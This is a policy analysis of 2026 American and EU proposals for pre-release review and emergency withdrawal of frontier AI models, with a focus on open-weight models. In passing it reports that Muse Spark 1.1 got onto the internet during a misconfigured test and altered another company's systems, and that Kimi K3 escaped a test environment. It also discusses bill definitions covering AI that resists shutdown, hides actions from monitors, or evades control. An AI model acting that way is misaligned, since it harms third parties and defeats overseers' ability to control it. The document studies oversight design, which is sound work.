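OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). Critics on the right and left went further and called the system licensing in practice. On the day of the limited launch, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the supposedly voluntary programme had turned out to be an involuntary preapproval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president now decides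 what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without explicit authority from Congress.

Much of this argument rests on the government having forced Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier. OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching on its own schedule, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. In August, industry executives still said that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone found a safety problem afterwards (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

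The critics are right that OpenAI waited for permission, but one launch and a 13-day delay may not amount to a settled system. Companies also accept voluntary rules for their own reasons, as Just Security points out, and OpenAI said it saw the limited launch as the best route to a wide one. In one respect the informal arrangement was worse for OpenAI than a licence would have been, because licensing laws usually give an applicant published criteria, a deadline and some way to appeal, while OpenAI had a list and some feedback.

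Officials could not have handled an open-weight model this way. A partner that receives the weights can copy them, and one leak would end the restriction for good. The equivalent request would be for the developer to keep the weights private and offer the model only as an online service until the tests were finished.

### The August framework and its exemption

On 4 August, officials showed the finished framework to staff from leading AI companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The officials did not publish it, so most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

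Ramkumar's sources said that the relevant capabilities were cybersecurity and hacking, and that the framework would probably apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit anything. A company and the White House could disagree about whether a model was state-of-the-art.

During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

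The exemption for open models came from this framework. The June order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, so officials could presumably drop the exemption without a new order from the president. The framework also states that it should not be read as restricting open models once they are public.

Industry pressure probably contributed to the exemption. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says the campaign's real target was a set of proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Axios another explanation,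 that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

The exemption gives developers an incentive to choose the kind of release they can never undo, because it lets them avoid review. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, for example, was closed, but Meta announced in August that it would publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). If both models had been capable enough to count as state-of-the-art, the framework would have covered Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta could still switch off, and exempted Muse Spark 1.2.

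Open-model developers were unsure whether the exemption would benefit them. Fortune (2026) reported that some people expected it to help companies that were catching up, because they would face fewer obstacles, while others feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Some companies did not know whether they could submit an open model voluntarily. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so they had little chance to find out.

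### Whether the exemption lasted

The exemption looked temporary from the start. Officials said at the same 4 August meetings with companies that they were considering adding open models, according to *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article (Mitchell, 2026).

About a week later, WIRED reported more definite plans, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). A White House official expected the framework to cover open models within months. These models would be tested before release once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials worried that businesses would avoid open models if only closed ones could get government approval, which would discourage American companies from making open models. They also worried that a test of up to 30 days would slow development.

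No public source shows whether the change took place, and in mid-October Conner still treated the framework's coverage as unresolved. The exemption may or may not have ended by December 2026. Because the framework is secret, officials could have changed it without telling anyone except the companies they brief.

American open models were at least approaching the level the official named. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, matched the general ability that public closed models had reached in early June, after Mythos Preview came out and shortly before GPT-5.6 did. But general ability is a poor guide to hacking ability, so Ergo may still have been well short of the level the official named. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in British hacking tests, but its developer is in Beijing and has little reason to join a voluntary American programme.

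### The argument over exempting open models

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). The developer of a closed model controls the model, its safeguards and the servers it runs on, so reviewers can examine what customers will use. After an open model is published, people retrain it, compress it and connect it to other software, and soon there are thousands of versions. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still give users false confidence.

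Oktenli would have the government test high-risk systems where they run. An agent with passwords, a web browser and a connection to a live network can do real damage, while a model stored in an online library can do nothing by itself. The test would cover the whole system, including its tools and permissions.

This would work well for a hospital or a power company, which has reason to cooperate, but it would do very little about a criminal who has a private copy and will not submit it for testing. The rapid spread of altered versions also supports the opposite of Oktenli's conclusion, because if nobody can test all the versions later, the weeks before publication are the last time a decision can affect every copy.

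Oktenli's other main objection is that large companies can pay for months of legal and compliance work but smaller developers cannot, and that China would gain if American open models became slower and more expensive to release. A 30-day review would certainly hurt. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December, and a review would have increased that lag by about a sixth, unless Amazon could have used the time for other preparations. But the burden on small developers depends on where officials set the threshold. Very few small companies can afford to train a model near the frontier, and a high threshold would exempt the rest.

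MacCarthy argues that ordinary use of a model carries similar risks whether or not the developer publishes the weights. An outside testing company set up a security test incorrectly, which allowed Muse Spark 1.1 to get onto the internet and alter another company's internal systems. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the same tests just because Meta plans to publish its weights. Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped from a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

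Critics usually reply that safety checks on an open model are pointless because users can remove the guardrails. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove guardrails from closed models, through distillation or further training, and that this is no reason to leave guardrails out. The comparison is weak because distillation produces a different model, which may be less capable, and a company that lets customers retrain its closed model can watch what they do and stop them. Someone who has the weights can retrain the original model without the company being able to monitor or stop them.

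The rest of MacCarthy's answer is better. Most people who use an open model never try to remove its guardrails, so good guardrails still prevent accidents and casual misuse. Reviewers can also remove the guardrails themselves and measure what the model can do, and the objection does not apply to that kind of test.

MacCarthy argues that a review has "teeth" only if the government can ban the models that fail, and that every model, including Chinese ones, should have to comply before it can enter the American market. That would require the kind of mandatory power that the June order disclaims. Voluntary review of the strongest American open models would be a far smaller step. It would give officials some warning and delay developers by a few weeks, which seems reasonable given that nobody can reverse the release of an open model.

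### Mandatory alternatives

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would make testing compulsory. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in September 2025, before the order. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day, and LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no later action.

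The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. The programme would run classified tests and try to bypass a model's guardrails with methods at least as strong as real attackers' methods. The bill defines deployment to include open-source release, so a developer that published the weights of a covered model would have the same duties as one that sold access to it.

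| | Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed US models with state-of-the-art capabilities | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Open-weight models | Exempt as of August 2026 | Covered |
| Who tests | Officials from several agencies | The Energy Department |
| Main dangers | Hacking | Loss of control, weapons, attacks on infrastructure, deception, harm to civil liberties and jobs |
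| What the developer provides | Access for up to 30 days | Weights, code, training data and design details on request |
| Penalty for staying out | None in the order | At least $1 million a day |

The bill's threshold counts the arithmetic operations that go into training. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights that the model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Suppose that a developer trains a model that uses 50 billion weights per token on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is about one eleventh of the threshold. The developer could triple both numbers and still fall slightly short.

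A threshold of this kind is easy to apply because a developer knows before training starts whether the bill will cover the model, but it is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and distillation lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities with little computing power. Some efficient open models could therefore be dangerous and remain outside the bill, as could small models specialised in biology. The NSA's benchmark measures ability directly, but only in hacking, and a developer cannot know the result until the model exists. A law could use computing power to decide which models officials test, and the test results to decide what happens next.

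According to LegisLetter, the bill would require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so a company that complied fully but got alarming results could apparently still release its model. The Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system within 360 days, with recommendations on standards or licensing, so Congress would decide later whether a bad result should block a release.

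The daily fine also suits closed models better than open ones. A company that offers an untested model as a service can end the violation by switching it off. If a company has published untested weights, it can stop distributing them or join the programme late, but the copies will stay in use. The fine would therefore have to deter companies from releasing open models untested.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed aviation safety as a different model for mandatory testing. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an airliner before it carries passengers. The FAA can also ground the aircraft later if a fault appears, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Major changes to an approved design need further approval.

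The comparison to the FAA fits closed models fairly well. For open-weight models, only the approval before first use applies. No agency can shut down a model running on thousands of private machines, and people who retrain one at home will not seek approval for the change. The FAA can tolerate some mistakes in its first inspection because it can correct them later. A regulator of open weights would need to be more cautious before release, or accept that some of its mistakes will be permanent.

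### Reviewing weights that others will change

A review can estimate how dangerous a model could become when people modify it after release, but it cannot certify those modified versions in advance. Reviewers would retrain the model as an attacker might and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would need the weights or the developer's help to do this. The June order provides only for "access", which could mean just the ability to send the model requests, whereas S. 2938 would let the Energy Department demand the weights.

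It would also be hard to fit a review that included retraining into 30 days unless the developer had already done much of the work. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days without retraining.

Open and closed models are best reviewed at different times. Officials' request in August for nearly finished models makes sense for closed ones, because a company can add filters or tighten account checks in the last few weeks. Those measures don't apply when people run downloaded weights on their own computers. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of an open model during training is a more durable protection, and much of that depends on the training data the developer chooses months earlier. A reviewer who finds such knowledge in the final month can recommend delaying or cancelling the release, but removing it thoroughly might require training the model again. The order does let developers approach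 the government during development. For an open model, an early check of the data and first results, followed by a test of the final weights, would be more useful than a single test at the end.

A review can also give defenders time to prepare, even if the developer eventually releases the model. Trusted partners could use the model on the developer's servers to find and repair flaws before attackers have it. An extra month with the open model would add little if defenders could already use a closed model with the same abilities five months earlier. It would help much more if an open model were the first to acquire a dangerous ability.

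Open weights give reviewers one advantage because a published file never changes. Oktenli recommends that developers publish a hash of each model, a short code computed from the file that shows whether two copies are identical. Officials could then repeat their tests on the same model a year later, with better attack methods and better software around it. With a closed service, they would need the company to keep the old version available. Officials could not recall copies already downloaded, but the later results would show how much a model's dangerous abilities tend to grow after release, and reviewers could allow for that growth when they judge the next model.

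Suppose officials consider a model too dangerous to publish if it can complete 50% of a set of attacks. A new model completes 25% as the developer built it and 38% after reviewers retrain it. If earlier models typically gained another 15 percentage points in the year after publication, the reviewers should expect this one to reach 53% and advise against releasing the weights, even though every version they tested scored below 50%.

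## Emergency orders to restrict or withdraw a model

An emergency order is an official's binding instruction to a developer to restrict, suspend or withdraw a dangerous model, and a developer that disobeys faces legal penalties. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, reviewers can advise a developer not to publish such a model, but the developer can ignore them.

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would let the federal government issue emergency orders to restrict or withdraw an AI model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a danger before it has hurt anyone. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act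 after something has gone wrong. The European Commission already has this kind of power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA | European Commission |
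| Trigger | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Models in scope | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developed with computing worth more than $100 million | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Possible orders | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Cut off users, stop the system or shut it down | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
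| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; ten years in prison if wilful | $20 million per day | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What would trigger an order under the FRONTIER Act

The bill develops one part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a wider discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

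Before issuing a final order, the Secretary of Commerce must find in writing that a developer's work on a model, its release of the model or its own use of it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

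1. giving help that is not publicly available with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The first item covers deliberate misuse, so the Secretary could act against a model even when it works exactly as its user wishes. This matters for open-weight models because the main fear about them is that criminals will misuse them.

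The bill uses "imminent" loosely to mean a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself doesn't have to be near. A foreseeable and material risk is arguably present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if an attacker would need a year to prepare. A court might still require more urgency, given the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". Developers would have to report some incidents that harmed nobody, such as the theft of a model's weights, but an emergency order would require the prospect of mass casualties or enormous damage. The Secretary could still act before such harm occurred, so the objection applies better to smaller harms. For example, a model might help thousands of criminals steal modest sums in separate attacks, none of which would reach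 $1 billion.

The bill is unclear about whether officials should consider other AI models when they assess marginal risk. Its first item counts only help that "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from an existing open model is publicly available. A separate exclusion covers information already available in similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). That exclusion would be almost pointless for weapons if the first item already excluded help from other AI models. The better reading is therefore that officials should compare a model with books, websites and laboratories, and ignore other AI models.

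On that reading, the Secretary could stop the second dangerous open model as well as the first. In the illustrative calculation above, publishing the second model did slightly more good than harm, because a similar one was already public. The developer could still argue that its own release would not "materially contribute" to an attack. It could not ask the Secretary to weigh the benefits, because the test for an emergency order doesn't include them. Elsewhere, the bill requires the outside assessors who check the largest developers to ask whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

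### How the bill treats open weights

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a company could share weights with outside testers without deploying the model.

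The bill also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had been selling access to a model and then decided to publish its weights would have to issue a new public report, including any assessments it had made of the catastrophic risk. This rule is sensible because a risk may be acceptable only while the company can monitor its users.

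The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, which is a weakness for open models. By the time an official reads the report and finds the danger, thousands of people might already have downloaded the weights. The timing matters little for a closed model, because the Secretary can read the report on launch day and suspend the service that evening.

Some developers would give earlier warning. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would send the government regular summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would have 72 hours to refer a case to the Secretary after concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A smaller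 developer of an open model would have neither duty. The Secretary could still issue an order against it, but officials would first have to learn of the risk in some other way, such as a voluntary review, and the August framework left open models out of that review.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as in the Senate bill S. 2938 and would exclude the same efficient or specialised models. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they could not extend the bill to such a model, regardless of its test results.

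### What the Secretary of Commerce could order

The Secretary could suspend or restrict all or part of a developer's activity with a model, including training. The bill allows orders that apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access. An order could, for example, forbid a company from publishing a model's weights but let it keep selling online access to the model. For most dangerous open models, that would be the best order available, because customers would keep much of the benefit and the company could still monitor for misuse.

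An order can also restrict a model until its developer adds safeguards. The Secretary might require better filters for a closed model, but a useful condition for an open model would have to apply to the weights. For example, the Secretary could forbid publication until the developer had removed dangerous knowledge of virology and shown that retraining did not easily restore it.

The power works in two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts up to 45 days. During that time, the Secretary can make the full finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and replaced it with a final order on its last day, the two orders would last 135 days in total, until 14 July. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal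 requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift an order as soon as the developer meets its conditions or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

Those 135 days are close to the five months that open models took in 2026 to match Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. By the first renewal, another developer might have published an equally dangerous model. The Secretary would then have to decide whether holding back the first model still achieved anything.

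Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. For a closed model, this does little harm. But a developer determined to publish its weights could do so in the hours between the warning and the order, without disobeying any order. The Secretary can skip the warning if the risk is too imminent to allow one. A bill written with open weights in mind might let the Secretary freeze publication for a few days while the developer responds.

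An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. It would automatically cover modified versions of the model, including compressed versions and mixtures with other models. It would also cover later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, so the developer could not evade the order by distilling the model into a new one.

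These rules extend the order to more models but not to many more people. If a stranger downloaded the weights before the order and retrained them at home, the order would cover the retrained model but wouldn't bind the stranger, who has no dealings with the developer. The Secretary might be able to issue the stranger a separate order. The bill counts operations from both the original training and later changes, so a person who retrains a published frontier model could arguably become a "frontier developer" too. That reading would turn thousands of hobbyists into frontier developers, which the bill's sponsors may not have intended, and officials would still have to find each one and serve an order.

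Anyone bound by an order who violates it risks a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. Like the daily fine in S. 2938, this penalty suits closed models better than open ones, because a company that published weights on Monday and deleted its files on Tuesday might owe only $20 million. The criminal penalty therefore matters more for open models, since an executive who would accept a $20 million fine as a cost of business would probably hesitate to risk prison. A person who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to break it, could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison.

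The FRONTIER Act would also make this the only procedure that federal officials, including the president, could use to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use an older law to avoid the time limits unless that law expressly referred to the new section.

The bill had made little visible progress by the autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing in August for the committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. He wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model library Hugging Face. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders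 to act on AI immediately. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill would instead make companies keep the technical ability to switch off their AI systems, and would let the government tell them to use it. Lieu published a draft dated 13 July 2026 and introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives ten days later as H.R. 9917, with the same title and statement of purpose. Some of the draft's details may differ in H.R. 9917, since sponsors can change a bill's wording before introducing it.

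Under the draft, companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the director of CISA. Following an incident, the Secretary could order a company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what had happened, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to keep the model's weights and usage records, tell its users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The penalty could be up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The draft has no criminal penalties.

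Under the draft bill, the Secretary would only have to consider requiring a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, when writing the rules. This is weaker than the description in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, which says the bill would establish such a response. The graduated steps would apply when there was evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, so a rule could make companies prepare to act before one occurred. The Secretary could give emergency orders only after an incident "has occurred".

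The draft also sets no end date for an order. The company can challenge the order, but the Secretary has no duty to renew it or to lift it when the danger has passed. The FRONTIER Act is much more careful on this point.

#### Whether it covers a developer that only publishes weights

In almost every case it does not. The draft covers a company only if the company meets all of these requirements:

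1. It operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a larger system that includes one.
2. It makes the technology available to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A developer that only publishes weights might meet the first requirement by running the model for its own staff. It would probably fail the second, because the examples before "other similar mechanism" are both ways to use a model on somebody else's computer, while a download gives people the model itself. A lawyer could still argue that the phrase covers a download page. The revenue requirement is even harder to meet, since free downloads bring in no money. The draft also exempts anyone who provides a model only for personal,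 academic or non-commercial use, which would cover many universities and non-profit laboratories.

Many developers of open models also sell online access to them, and the draft would cover those that earned enough from it. The Secretary could then shut down the developer's own service but not private copies of the model. The draft could also cover a cloud company that ran somebody else's open model for customers, if the company earned $500 million from the technology.

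The revenue requirement might also be a problem for closed models. If "such technology" means one particular model, the developer of a model launched in March would not yet be covered, because the model earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means all the company's large models together, this problem doesn't arise. The second reading makes more sense, but the draft is unclear.

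The Secretary could change the result by regulation. The draft requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of the law taking effect and every year after that, and to consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available" when doing so. This is the draft's only direct reference to how developers release weights. Because nobody can shut down open models, the Secretary might either exempt them or include their developers.

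Including them would mean the law required a publisher to be able to stop the model from running. If this duty applied to every copy, developers could comply only by keeping the weights private, so the rule would amount to a ban on large open models. A court might doubt that Congress meant to permit such a ban through a power to update definitions. If the duty applied only to the publisher's own service, the publisher could comply easily, but the order would do little to reduce the danger.

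#### Whether deliberate misuse counts as an incident

The draft was clearly written with disobedient AI systems in mind. Incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. These count as incidents even if they harm no one. The only other category is conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

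Suppose a customer of an online service tells an AI agent to attack a hospital network, and the attack causes $150 million in damage. The attack would probably count as an incident because, although the customer intended it, the company that developed and operates the model did not, and its terms of service presumably forbid it. This would be less certain if the customer had only asked the model for instructions and then carried out the attack personally, because the company could argue that the customer's conduct had caused the damage.

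A criminal who runs an open model on a private server is probably its operator, so the operator intended the attack but the developer did not. The phrase "a developer or operator" could mean that only one of them must not have intended the conduct, in which case the attack counts, or that neither may have intended it, in which case it does not. The draft does not specify which meaning applies. The question may not matter in practice for open weights, since the Secretary can give orders only to a covered company, and often there would be no such company.

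A more serious problem is that the Secretary can act only after an incident. If police arrest someone who has used a model to plan the release of a virus, there may be no incident, because nobody has died and the model has obeyed its user. The draft also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, so a test showing that a model can help an amateur make a weapon would not let the Secretary act. By contrast, a closed model that hid a trivial action from its monitor outside a test would meet the definition. The power is therefore very broad for large online services and almost absent for open-weight models.

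### The European Commission's power

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act calls a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market a "provider". Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one.

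The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do significant harm across society. The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. These measures need only be "necessary and appropriate", like all the others in the article. Read literally, the article lets the Commission remove a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a safety improvement. But EU law requires officials to choose measures in proportion to their aim, so the Commission would be unwise to order a withdrawal without an evaluation or equally convincing evidence.

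The Commission can require access to a model, including its source code, in order to evaluate it. It may also begin a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, and it can make those commitments binding. This procedure has no fixed timetable, which leaves room for a negotiated solution but makes it poorly suited to a release that is only a week away.

The maximum fine under the AI Act depends on the company's size. A provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, about as much as a month of maximum daily fines under the FRONTIER Act. A small laboratory could face a fine of €15 million even if its turnover was less than that. The AI Act has no prison sentences for ignoring a withdrawal request.

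#### The open-source exemptions

The AI Act relaxes some rules for open models, but the exemptions are narrow. Article 53 exempts the provider of a qualifying open model from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 54 exempts a qualifying provider outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

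To qualify, a model needs a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. A licence that forbids some commercial uses would disqualify a model even if its weights were public. Neither exemption applies to a model that poses a systemic risk. The law presumes that a model may pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model on the basis of its abilities. It could use this power if an efficient open model turned out to be dangerous, but not for a specialised biological model such as Evo, which is not general-purpose.

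Neither exemption mentions Article 93, so an open-source licence can spare a provider some paperwork but does not protect it from an order to withdraw the model. The Act's other exemption, for open-source AI systems, also leaves the rules on general-purpose models in place. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, which would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI and would not change the withdrawal power.

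The larger limits come from the nature of open weights. The Act defines a recall as a measure to get a system back from the organisations using it, or to disable it, and a withdrawal as a measure concerning a product still in the supply chain. Both terms come from the law on physical products, where a manufacturer can collect faulty toasters from shops and offer refunds to people who have already bought one. The provider of an open model can only take down its own files and ask other people to delete their copies.

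The Commission's powers usually don't extend to people who modify a model, either. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing guardrails takes far less.

### One dangerous model under all three laws

This hypothetical case assumes that both American bills have become law in the form described above. An American company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, using $150 million worth of computing power. The company has no online service and plans to publish the weights for anyone to download, in Europe as well as the United States. Ten days before the planned release, government testers retrain the model to remove its refusals. They find that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous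 virus, giving help that no book, website or other model provides. Nobody has yet used the model to hurt anyone.

The FRONTIER Act would work well at this point. The model is above the threshold, the testers have evidence of a risk to far more than 50 people, and the planned release makes that risk impending. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order that forbids publication but lets the company keep sharing the weights with a few trusted testers. With ten days left, officials might have time to notify the company first. If they suspected that it would publish immediately, they would have to argue that the danger was too imminent for a warning, and the company could dispute that if it had promised to wait ten days. After the order took effect, the company would have up to 45 days to show that it could remove the dangerous knowledge. If it could not, a final order would follow.

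The Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security no power in this case, because the company has no hosted service and no revenue from the model, and a discovery made in testing isn't an incident. Even if the company ran a large online business, the Secretary would have to wait until an incident occurred.

The Commission might not be able to use Article 93 in this case. The article applies to providers, and the AI Act's definition of a provider requires placing a model on the market, which this company has not yet done. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading because they count a model's life from the start of its main training run, but the company could reasonably argue that Article 93 does not yet apply. If the company had already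 sold online access to the model in Europe, most of this uncertainty would disappear because the model would be on the market. The Commission could then ask the company to keep the weights private.

If the testers made the same discovery a week after publication, when people had already downloaded 20,000 copies, much less of the danger would still be within anyone's control.

The Secretary of Commerce could order the company to remove its download page and publish no improved versions. This would stop casual downloads from the official source and prevent the company from making the model more capable, but it would not bind people who already had copies. The company might even argue that the order had to end, because the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to lift an order if the restricted activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. With 20,000 copies in circulation, the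 company could say that its download page added almost nothing to the danger, and this argument would become stronger as more copies spread. The Secretary could answer that an easy official download still attracts people who would not search for a copy elsewhere, which is plausible in the first week but harder to maintain after six months.

The Commission would have a clearer legal position than before, because the model would now be on the EU market. It could ask the company to withdraw and recall the model. If the company deleted its files and published a warning, it would have done most of what it could, and the Commission would struggle to prove that copies survived through the company's intent or negligence.

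The Secretary of Homeland Security would still have no incident to act on. If someone used a downloaded copy four months later to make the virus and 12 people died, that would be enough deaths for an incident under the Kill Switch Act, provided that "unintended by a developer or operator" covers an attack intended by the person running the model. But the Act still wouldn't cover the company that published the weights, and the attacker's copy would have been running on a private computer. The Secretary could give an order only if a large cloud company also offered the model and earned at least $500 million from the technology, and that order would shut down a service the attacker had never used.

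## Export controls used to stop a model

The emergency powers in the two American bills don't exist yet, but the Commerce Department has already used an older law to similar effect. On 12 June 2026, it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's closed models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer that evening. An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending an item or technology to a foreign country or a foreign person.

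### How export law treats software and technology

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. "Technology" means, roughly, the information needed to develop or use a controlled item.

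A company may need an export licence because its product is on a control list, where each entry has a code. It may also need one for an unlisted product if the buyer or intended use is dangerous enough, as with sales to a hostile country's military intelligence service.

A company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's own country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, which includes an engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa.

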